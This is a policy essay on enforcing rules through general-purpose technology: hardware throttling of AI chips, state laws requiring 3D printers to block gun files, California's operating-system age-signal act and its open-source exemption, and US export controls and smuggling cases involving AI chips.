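A chip can measure how much computing it does more easily than what the computing is for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists quantities that AI chips sold with a licence could count, including running time, energy, multiplications and data sent to memory. An accurate count might support a rule about very large training runs, but Monfared and colleagues warn that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs.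 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into the hardware as still largely theoretical.

Another approach is to slow down AI without first having to recognise it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated a data-centre GPU and restricted parts of its memory system that language models depend on heavily. Cutting the L2 cache, a fast on-chip memory, to an eighth of its size made the chip about 80% slower at processing a user's prompt. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing of the answer by a similar amount. Six programs for graphics, scientific computing and other work generally slowed down much less, whereas switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything.

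Ma and Forzani's throttle is built into the chip and has no software controls, so a leaked driver could not remove it. But the results come from a simulation, and the six sample programs represent only a small part of what else people do with GPUs. Ma and Forzani treat the decision about when to apply the throttle as a separate problem, to be solved by a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority. The throttle can spare a weather simulation, but it cannot distinguish a language model that writes malware from one that fixes it.

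## 3D printers that must refuse to print guns

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could require every 3D printer sold there to check each print job and refuse to make guns, though neither state requires any blocking yet. A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, usually by laying down thin layers of melted plastic. It is general-purpose in the same way as a computer, because the same machine can make a toy, a hinge or a prosthetic hand depending on the file.

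Governments had first tried to control the files. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published the design of a mostly plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take the files down, citing the same arms export rules that officials had used against encryption software. By then, people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times. About a third of US states now restrict "ghost guns" (homemade guns without serial numbers). The Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026) points out that those laws apply to the people who make the guns, while the new ones apply to the equipment.

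### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. Its text, published by the New York State Senate as *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines blocking technology as any built-in measure "capable of ensuring" that a printer will not start a job until an algorithm has determined that the file would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. Those parts include major components and pistol converters, small devices that make a semi-automatic pistol fire continuously. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut material away, such as milling machines.

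The legislature left the hardest question to a working group of experts, which three state bodies had to convene by late August 2026. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, and the state's criminal justice agency then has nine months to write the rules. A ban on selling printers without blocking technology starts a year later, around May 2029 if everyone takes the full time allowed. If the group instead reports that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group changes its mind.

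The penalties for printer companies look oddly weak. The sales section of the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per product, but only for a "gun industry member". The budget act (New York State Legislature, 2026) defines this as a business that deals in guns, ammunition, gun parts or gun files, so an ordinary printer manufacturer does not seem to qualify. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the manufacturer's sales, and anyone harmed by a violation could sue. Licensed gunsmiths may buy an unblocked printer with the attorney general's permission.

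The act also makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give gun-making files to anyone who lacks both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence, unless the sender reasonably believes the recipient won't misuse them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had objected to felony charges in the original proposal. The act does not make it a crime for owners to remove the blocking technology from their own printers.

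### Why California's ban may never start

California's law, AB 2047, began as a much stricter bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June 2026 version, under which manufacturers had to attest that each model contained blocking technology and the state would publish a list of approved printers. Selling any other printer would have been illegal from December 2029. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), which collects official summaries of successive versions, shows that the bill also allowed civil lawsuits against sellers and made it a crime to disable the blocking technology with intent to make firearms. Earlier versions included civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The Senate removed the criminal offense in July, and the attestations, the list and the lawsuits in August.

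Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained on 26 September 2026. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, a ban on sales now depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards:

1. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice checks every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for gun-blocking technology in 3D printers.
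2. If it has, the department decides whether the standard demonstrates that blocking is technologically feasible.
3. If it does, the department has 24 months to publish its own minimum requirements.
4. A year after that, selling a printer that doesn't meet them becomes illegal.

Nobody is required to write the standard, and if ASTM has not published one by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking, in which case the ban would never start. ASTM's standards come from committees of volunteers, many of whom work for companies that make or use the products, so printer manufacturers may have some say in whether their own obligation begins. A committee could also publish a method for testing blocking software without showing that any existing software passes. Even if a standard were ready for the first check in July 2027, the ban might not start until the middle of 2030.

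California had reason to be careful. An earlier law required new pistol models to stamp an identifying code on each cartridge they fired, and when it took effect in 2013, gunmakers stopped bringing new models to the state. The legislature later made that requirement conditional on an official finding that the technology was viable. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* says the department has since issued performance standards, so a condition like this doesn't necessarily end a requirement.

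### Two ways to recognise a gun part

A design file usually describes an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles. Slicer software on the owner's computer cuts the mesh into layers and turns each one into instructions such as "move to this point while releasing this much plastic". The printer often receives only those instructions. The same object produces different instructions if the owner turns it on its side or chooses thinner layers, so a check inside the printer has to reconstruct the shape first. A check in the slicer is easier to build, but the owner can use a different slicer.

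Once the software has the shape, it can compare that shape with a library of known gun files. New York's law allows the state to build such a library, including scans of guns that police have seized, and to share it with manufacturers. The simplest comparison uses a digital fingerprint of the file, which almost never flags the wrong object but misses a known gun file after any change. A more tolerant method measures the distances between thousands of pairs of points on the surface and compares their overall pattern with those in the library. This still works when someone rotates the object or alters it slightly.

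However, a library won't include the newest designs, so printers would need regular updates. A person who wants to print guns would have a strong reason to refuse them, just as miners kept Nvidia's faulty driver. The tolerant method also needs a threshold for how closely an object can resemble a known gun part before the printer refuses it. A looser threshold catches more revised gun parts but also blocks more harmless objects, such as brackets and tool handles.

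The other method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from many examples what gun parts look like and then looks for them in new files. In the Los Angeles Times, the engineer Solomon Diamond compared this to a phone app that identifies trees or flowers from a photograph. But a gun designer can disguise many parts by changing their shape without changing what they do. A toy pistol also looks far more like a gun than most working gun components do. New York's definition includes parts "designed and intended" for converting a weapon, and software can't determine intent from a part's shape.

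### How many alarms would be wrong

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Suppose that the printers in one state run 10 million jobs a year and that one job in 100,000 is a gun part. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. There are then 100 forbidden jobs and 9,999,900 lawful ones. Suppose also that the detector catches 95 of the 100. The number of false alarms depends on how often it refuses a harmless file:

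| Harmless files refused | False alarms a year | Gun parts caught | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,999 | 95 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 95 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 95 | 51% |

For most of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless file in 100,000. A fingerprint check could probably achieve that, but it would be very hard for a classifier meant to catch new designs.

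How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Both laws only require the printer to refuse the job. If it reported its owner to the police, a 99% error rate would be intolerable. A hobbyist who prints 200 objects a year would get a false alarm once every five years at the middle rate in the table and about twice a year at the highest, which is annoying but bearable. A company that prints 100,000 parts a year would have 100 jobs wrongly refused even at the middle rate, and would need a quick way to get them approved, which neither law provides.

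The errors would also repeatedly affect the same people, such as makers of toys, costumes or replica weapons. California exempts printers used only for entertainment-industry props. EFF objected that this exemption helps the big studios but not independent film-makers or people who make their own costumes.

### The evidence for adding friction

Supporters of the laws can point to a steep rise in ghost guns. US Justice Department figures in the Los Angeles Times show that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The department didn't say how many were 3D-printed, and many ghost guns in those years came from kits of partly finished parts. The figures therefore show that people who want untraceable guns will make them at home if it is easy, but not that 3D printers caused the increase.

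There is less evidence about printed guns specifically. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026) relies on a count of recoveries in twenty cities by Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored the California bill. *New York DA Proposes Law to Stop Sharing Digital 3D Printed Gun Blueprints*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, counted at least 30 arrests across 16 states in 2024 in connection with printed guns or parts. That is a small number in a country with so many shootings, though arrests must miss most of the people who print guns. Police say the man who killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in 2024 probably used a printed gun.

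Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, argues that regulating both the files and the machines would put additional barriers in the way of people who want to make illegal weapons, according to 3DPrint.com's *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. A pistol converter costs only a few dollars to print, and a teenager with a family printer and a popular file doesn't need to know much about guns or software. If the printer blocked the file, some of these people would give up. Most of them probably use a few well-known designs, which a library can catch with few false alarms.

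This is the best argument for the laws, and it doesn't require a detector that recognises every gun. But nobody has tested it yet. A casual maker could also look for another file, borrow an older printer or buy a gun illegally, which is not especially difficult in the United States. Bragg's office has also asked websites that host design files to block access to those for gun parts, which applies a similar check where the files are distributed, without restricting the printer.

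### Is this DRM again?

Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, sympathised with the aims of New York's proposal but thought it would fail for the same reason as DRM, because both try to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things. EFF developed the comparison in a series of posts that includes *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026). EFF argues that blocking technology won't stop anyone determined to print a gun, but will give manufacturers an excuse to lock customers into their own software, parts and materials, as some makers of ordinary printers already do with ink.

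The comparison with copy protection is largely right technically. The owner has the machine at home, and many 3D printers run open-source control software that anyone may replace. One person can write a version without the check and publish it for everyone with the same model. A design that passes the check on one printer will pass on every other printer that uses the same check. Hobbyists can build a working printer from common parts, and more than 3 million printers already existed worldwide before either state required anything.

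Manufacturers could make the check much harder to remove by using secure boot, which kept unapproved software off the Xbox One for more than twelve years. But they would also have to block the open-source software that many owners prefer, which would give them much more control over lawful users. EFF complains that the blocking won't work and that it will lock customers in. These complaints are partly alternatives, because the check will be easy to remove from any printer that still lets owners install their own software.

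The comparison with copy protection is weaker once somebody breaks the lock. Anyone can copy an unlocked film, but an unlocked 3D printer supplies guns only to its owner and the people the owner gives or sells them to. Everyone else who wants to print a gun still has to find an unblocked printer or a file that gets past the block, then print and assemble the weapon. If half of them give up, there will probably be fewer printed guns, so a restriction that some people get around could still do some good.

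EFF also complained that legislators had lowered California's standard before the Assembly passed the bill. The bill originally required blocking software to stop a technically skilled user, but an amended version required only that it substantially reduce foreseeable attempts to get around it. EFF took this as an admission that the technology doesn't work. The amended standard also fairly describes what Bragg wants. The final law contains neither standard and leaves ASTM and the state to decide how well the software must resist circumvention.

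Some of EFF's strongest objections no longer apply. Its warning that California would effectively criminalise open-source printer software was about an earlier version of the bill, which made it a crime to disable the check. Unlike section 1201, neither state's final law punishes people for bypassing the restriction. California also protects people who share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology, so researchers there face less legal risk than those who studied DVD encryption did.

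The objection about surveillance is stronger. EFF expects the checks either to send customers' designs to a company's servers or to depend on software that regularly connects to them. A check against a small library could run on the owner's equipment, but a large classifier that needs frequent retraining probably would not. Businesses that print confidential prototypes would have good reason to object. EFF also fears that a system built to detect guns will later be used to detect copyrighted shapes or political material. New York would need a new law to add anything other than gun files to its library, but nothing stops manufacturers from adding their own checks.

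These costs may affect people outside the two states. A comment in a Syracuse law journal, *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, predicts that manufacturers will include the technology in printers sold in all markets, because New York and California are too important to ignore. Similarly, American software companies in the 1990s left strong encryption out of their domestic products to avoid maintaining separate domestic and export versions.

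### Why banknote detection lasted

Many colour copiers have refused to copy banknotes since the 1990s, and some image-editing programs have refused to open pictures of them since about 2003. These restrictions on general-purpose equipment have largely survived. Supporters of blocking gun printing could reasonably ask why 3D printers should be different.

Banknotes are easier to detect because central banks design them to be. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found that a colour copier detected five small rings in a fixed arrangement, which appears many times on euro notes and on those of several other countries. On some American notes, the zeros in small yellow numbers form the same pattern. The copier only has to find this pattern, which hardly any ordinary picture contains, rather than judge whether a picture looks like money. Photoshop detects a different hidden mark,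 using software that a group of central banks supplied to Adobe, its publisher.

Central banks issue only a few new banknote designs a decade, and they can put the mark on every one. People who design printable guns release new versions whenever they like and won't add a mark that makes printers refuse them. The central banks also had to persuade only the few companies that made most of the world's colour copiers and popular image software. 3D printers come from many manufacturers, and some printer designs have no particular owner.

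The banknote check was never very hard to get round, because other image programs didn't include it. But few people had a lawful reason to do so. Artists and advertisers sometimes did, since American law allows them to reproduce banknotes at a clearly different size. As another measure against counterfeiting, many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to each page that record the printer's serial number and often the time of printing. EFF decoded one manufacturer's dots in 2005, and most owners had never heard of them. This gives some support to EFF's worry about what 3D printers might record.

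It is less clear that banknote detection reduced counterfeiting. According to the Secret Service, digital printers produced less than 1% of the counterfeit money recovered in the US in 1995 and nearly 60% in 2013. Better and cheaper printers explain much of the rise, and there might have been more forgeries without the detectors, but people plainly kept printing counterfeit money at home. A shop assistant can also check a banknote by feeling the paper and looking for the watermark, whereas nobody makes a similar check on a printed gun before someone fires it.

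## Age checks built into operating systems

From 1 January 2027, California will require operating systems such as Windows and iOS to ask for the age of each device's main user and pass an age range to apps. Somebody types in the answer, so the software does not have to recognise anything, unlike a printer that must detect gun parts. But the law originally also covered free operating systems that anyone may rewrite, and their users could have deleted the question. California exempted those systems in September 2026.

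### From the set-up screen to the app

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) in October 2025. Many privacy rules for children apply only when a company knows that a user is a child, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) explains why the usual ways of checking age are unsatisfactory. A child can easily lie to a website that asks for a birth date. Identity checks require users to send documents to dozens of companies, and many teenagers have no such documents. Software that estimates age from faces or behaviour needs a lot of personal data and is least reliable near the age limits.

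The act's author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, wanted the device to ask once, when a parent sets it up. Under the amended text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces, the system works like this:

1. When someone sets up an account, the operating system asks for the birth date or age of the device's main user. A parent or guardian answers for a child.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
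3. The app store requests the bracket from the operating system. An app's developer must also request it, from either of them, when the user downloads and launches the app.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. A developer with clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong must go by that information.

The age signal makes other laws harder to avoid, but it doesn't block anything by itself. One such law is a separate California law against addictive feeds for under-16s, which Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging in court, according to Boston 25 News' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*.

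The act doesn't require anyone to verify the age entered at setup, so a twelve-year-old who sets up her own laptop can claim to be thirty. An operating system provider that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable for the resulting wrong signal. This lack of verification is a larger gap than the one Linux leaves, because it exists on every system and takes no skill to exploit. The act's advantage over a website's birth-date box is that a parent will often enter the age.

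Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $2,500 per affected child if a violation is negligent and $7,500 if it is intentional. A company that deliberately left the question off 10,000 children's devices could owe $75 million. Even so, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap supported the act, as GigaLaw's *Calif. Age-Check Bill Supported by Tech Companies Signed Into Law* (2025) reports. The same companies had been sharply divided over app-store laws in Utah and Texas. Hollywood studios opposed the California act because a streaming account often serves a whole family on several devices.

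### Why Debian could not keep the question in place

AB 1043 defined an operating system provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the operating system on a computer, phone or other general-purpose computing device. The provider is plainly Apple for an iPhone, but it is much less clear who it is for Debian, a free operating system that volunteers have built around Linux since 1993. On HardenedBSD's wiki page *Age api*, open-source developers asked whether servers would need the age question and whether Microsoft would have to stop distributing MS-DOS 4.0, a system from the 1980s. Read literally, the definition could have covered a hobbyist who modified the Linux system on her own laptop.

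Debian could have added an age question to its installer fairly easily, since the installer already asks for a username and password. But it had no way to prevent people from removing the question. The username exists only on the owner's machine, and Debian runs no central account service that could detect a missing age or request it again. A PC running Debian also doesn't need Debian's approval for its software, whereas Apple can require an iPhone to request approval for each version of its software.

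California would also have had trouble finding someone who controlled Debian. The state could have sued the American charity that holds Debian's money and trademark, but the charity doesn't control the many other systems that people have built from Debian's code, or the servers around the world that hold copies of it. IlSoftware.it's *Linux escluso dalla verifica dell'età* (2026) points out that the act was written on the assumption that an identifiable party controls the system, its accounts and its infrastructure.

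Above all, Debian's users have the source code and permission to change it. One person could delete the age question and publish a version that everyone else could install. The change would spread like a class break, but nobody would have to defeat a lock first. Windows Central's *I knew Linux PCs would get a free pass* quotes a commenter who made the same point about Linux Mint, saying that nobody would have a reason to choose the version with the check. Biddle and his colleagues had said much the same about computers that check songs for a hidden mark.

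Some developers also refused to cooperate. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused system based on Android, announced in March 2026 that it would not comply with such laws, even if that meant nobody could sell devices with its software in some places.

California could have required PC makers to use secure boot to block any operating system without the age question, but this would also have locked out people who use Linux for ordinary work. It could also have required apps to check that the age signal came from unmodified software, since a modified system can report that every user is an adult. That check would need remote attestation, in which hardware sends another party a signed statement of what software the machine is running. California did neither, and the act does not penalize owners who remove the question from their own machines.

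### The exemption

The amending bill, AB 1856, began as a response to streaming companies' complaints about family accounts, which Newsom had asked the legislature to address when he signed the original act. By April 2026 the bill also limited the duty to operating systems with an account set-up feature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this would exclude systems that don't or can't provide one. This change might not have helped Debian, because its installer creates a local account.

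After months of complaints from Linux developers and privacy groups, a version of the bill published on 18 May added a broader exemption, Linuxiac's *California Bill Adds Open-Source Carve-Out to Age Verification Rules* (2026) reported. The exemption excludes from the definition of a provider anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software". The bill passed both houses in late August without a vote against it, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

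The exemption covers Debian, Fedora, Arch and most other versions of Linux. It also covers Ubuntu, whose publisher, Canonical, California could have fined, so it isn't limited to projects the state had no means of reaching. But forcing Canonical to ask users their age would have achieved little, because they could have switched to one of the many systems based on Ubuntu.

The exemption may be broader still. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) notes that it covers the person or entity that distributes open-source software, not just the software itself. Microsoft and Google both distribute open-source programs, so they could argue that they are exempt even for Windows and Android phones. The text allows this reading, and no court has ruled on it. But it would excuse nearly every company the act was written for, and judges usually avoid reading a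 law in a way that leaves it with almost no effect.

SteamOS, Valve's gaming system, is a more realistic borderline case because Valve builds it on Arch Linux but distributes it with the proprietary Steam store. According to Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law*, it isn't yet clear whether the act covers SteamOS.

Colorado's governor signed a similar law on 3 June 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026), with duties that start in July 2028. Its exemption is narrower than California's, which depends only on the software's licence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051* requires the same three freedoms for the exemption, but the provider must also place no technical or contractual restrictions on installing modified versions. A phone maker therefore could not qualify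 by publishing its source code and then using secure boot to reject any changes to it.

Colorado's law also leaves out most free software in other ways. It applies only to providers that run or pre-install an app store, and only to commercial stores. It excludes apps from free public code repositories and apps that don't process personal data. In California, even the developer of a simple calculator in an app store has to request the user's age bracket.

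### What the large companies have built

Microsoft has added an age interface for apps to Windows 11. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Age Signals for Apps* (2026), it divides users into five groups, because it splits California's youngest bracket at age ten. An app can also check whether anyone has verified the user's age. In early September 2026 the interface did not yet return usable ages, but Microsoft planned to activate it later that year. Microsoft's *Safe Participation Framework* (2026) presents the interface as a way to give developers trusted age signals while protecting privacy.

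According to its documentation, the interface works only for someone signed in with a Microsoft account. The security company Bitdefender says users can also stop apps from reading their account information, which may cause the request to fail. It isn't clear that this would satisfy California's act, which requires a signal when a developer asks for one and makes no exception for accounts that exist only on one PC. Colorado avoids the problem because its definition of an account covers only those that connect the operating system to an app store.

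Apple and Google have their own versions. Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy* describes settings, which a parent can control, that let an iPhone share the user's age range always or only after asking. Google says its interface works on phones with Android 6.0, released in 2015, or later. Google can therefore add the function to ten-year-old phones through its app store without waiting for manufacturers to update them, while Debian has no comparable control over its users' machines.

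### A sensible limit or a temporary one?

Supporters can argue that the exemption does little to reduce the act's reach. Nearly every phone in California runs Apple's or Google's software, and only a small share of home computers run Linux. Bloomberg Government's *App Stores Face Age Verification Task in Cleared California Bill* (2025) named only Alphabet and Apple as the companies that would be responsible under the original bill.

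A teenager who installs Debian affects only her own computer, unlike someone who shares an unlocked film, so an age-check law that reaches most children could still achieve most of its purpose. A similar exemption for open-weight AI models would be much harder to defend, because a single exempt copy might cause serious harm.

Device owners may also support age checks. People who buy copy-protected films gain nothing from the protection, but many parents want apps to treat their children as children. A parent can set up a phone, enter the child's age and keep the password. Amy Paschal, a sponsor of Colorado's law, argues in Colorado House Democrats' *ICYMI* (2026) that the state already restricts targeted advertising to minors, but that the restriction is difficult to apply without accurate ages.

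This is a good case for working through a few large companies, but it doesn't show that the signals will be accurate. TechRepublic reports that tests of Australia's social media restrictions for teenagers found that the big platforms still relied heavily on users' self-declared ages. If many Californian children set up their own devices, or parents enter a false age to avoid arguments, the act will fail mostly on iPhones and Windows PCs.

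Critics can reply that the exemption amounts to conceding the point about enforceability, and to a large extent it does. California exempts software because recipients may modify it, and that freedom also lets them remove the age question. Colorado's condition about installing modified versions makes the connection even closer. But the state's inability to keep a function in Debian doesn't mean it can't regulate Apple. The 1990s export rules greatly affected commercial software even though anyone could download PGP.

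Other critics expect the exemption to last only until legislators see open systems as a gap. TechSpot describes Linux as safe "for the time being". The act's history gives them some reason to worry. Wicks originally included websites but dropped them because of technical and policy complications, intending to return to them later. She tried to bring them back within months of the act's signing, before any operating system had sent a required signal. The May version of AB 1856, which contained the open-source exemption, would also have made browsers pass users' ages to websites. EFF welcomed the exemption but opposed the bill because it thought this expansion would harm users' speech, privacy and security.

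Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* reports that the legislature removed the browser and website duties before passing the bill. The final version also forbids requesting an age signal unless a law requires it. This partly addresses EFF's earlier warning, reported in Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age-verification law after backlash*, that the system could become infrastructure for wider identity tracking. Legislators first expanded the act and then scaled it back, so the bill supports both predictions about what they will do.

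The exemption will probably last as long as few children use the exempt systems. Pressure to end it would grow if a device that teenagers wanted, perhaps a handheld games console, ran an open system and sent no age signal. Asking its developers to add the question again would accomplish nothing, so legislators would have to regulate the hardware or the apps. Either would inconvenience far more adults than the present act's question on a set-up screen, and would probably meet more opposition.

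Brazil may provide an earlier test. Tom's Hardware reports that the country's online child-protection law still applies to GrapheneOS, whose developers have already said they would rather lose a market than comply. Brazil could act against shops that sell phones with GrapheneOS installed, but Brazilians who already own a compatible phone can download and install it.

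## Keeping track of exported AI chips

A government that can't control what people install on a machine may still be able to control who gets the machine. The United States has tried to do this with AI chips since 7 October 2022, when it first restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau doesn't need chips that recognise forbidden programs, but it does need to know where each chip is and who is using it, which has proved difficult.

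### Why chips are easier to control than files

Nvidia and a few other American companies design nearly all the advanced AI chips used outside China. Most of these companies rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. The US also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can regulate almost the whole supply through a few firms.

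Unlike PGP or DeCSS, which anyone could copy for free, every chip has to be made in a factory. Someone smuggling servers into China has to buy and ship each one. The thousands of chips needed for training are also bulky and use a lot of power. An eight-chip Nvidia server of the H100 generation weighs about 130 kg and can draw 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips in their servers weigh more than 160 tonnes and can draw over 12 megawatts, not counting cooling.

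The control therefore doesn't have to be perfect. If officials stop half the smuggled chips, only half of them reach China. But a chip sells for roughly $30,000 and works for years, so a few pallets are worth smuggling even if customs officers catch some of them.

### What China may buy or rent

American rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

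The bureau used to presume it would refuse a licence to sell such a powerful chip to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now consider applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show that American customers won't wait longer for their own orders, and that shipments to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the US. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The bureau still presumes it will refuse licences for anything more powerful, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

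The Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland wrote in early December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China, although it had permission to, and was telling investors to expect no revenue from the country. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

A Chinese company can also use a chip without importing it, by renting time on one in Malaysia and sending its data over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

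The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. Sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now requires a licence if the sender knows that the centre supplies, or will supply, large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that share their work. An H200 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

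Smaller rentals remain legal, and the recommender systems that online shops and social networks use are excluded. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running trained models.

The rule can also affect chips that left the US years ago. An owner who starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence first, and data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Exporters must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

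The rule added a general licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely transit points for smuggling. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

The part about renting may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act without one. Congress may settle the question, since one of the bills it was considering in December also covers remote access.

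### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used press investigations and other indirect evidence to estimate how many were smuggled in 2024. Their widely cited estimate ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000, which would be worth $4.2 billion at $30,000 per chip. The top of the range is dozens of times the bottom, so the estimate mainly shows that the trade is probably large.

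Figures from trade records are firmer but much smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the non-profit research group C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional smuggling routes. This figure is best read as a minimum, because smugglers try to disguise their shipments in such records.

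C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating for more than a year. The purchases aren't evidence of smuggling, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said his company counted every one of its chips there.

Prosecutions show how smugglers work, but not how common they are. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced his H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper. *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (The Wire China, 2026) describes it as an American-based operation that smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors said the operation had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty.

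A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the American server maker Super Micro Computer and two other men. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Super Micro, which was not charged, said the men had acted against its policies.

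Inspectors checked on the servers, but TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that the defendants allegedly set out dummies in Super Micro boxes with Super Micro labels while the real servers were already on their way to China.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company, accusing him of smuggling another $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The three cases add up to about $970 million, less than a quarter of the middle estimate for 2024 alone. If that estimate is roughly right, most smugglers have not been caught.

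The controls still seem to have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Smugglers also have to keep recruiting sellers and setting up front companies, any of which can lead investigators to them. Nvidia says it doesn't service or support smuggled systems, which matters more for a data centre full of delicate equipment than for one chip.

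### Locating a chip by its delay

In the Super Micro case, the servers were allegedly in one country while the paperwork placed them in another. Location verification is a check, by signal, audit or company statement, that an exported chip is where it is supposed to be. GPS is a poor way to do it, because its signals are weak inside buildings and fairly easy to imitate. A better method is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message:

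1. Each chip contains its own private key, and the verifier has the matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
4. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signals have covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km in a millisecond, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer, because part of the route might be a radio link, where signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond.

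Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan and even farther from mainland China, so a chip that replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could not be in either place. Bangkok is only a little over 800 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 5 milliseconds to rule out China.

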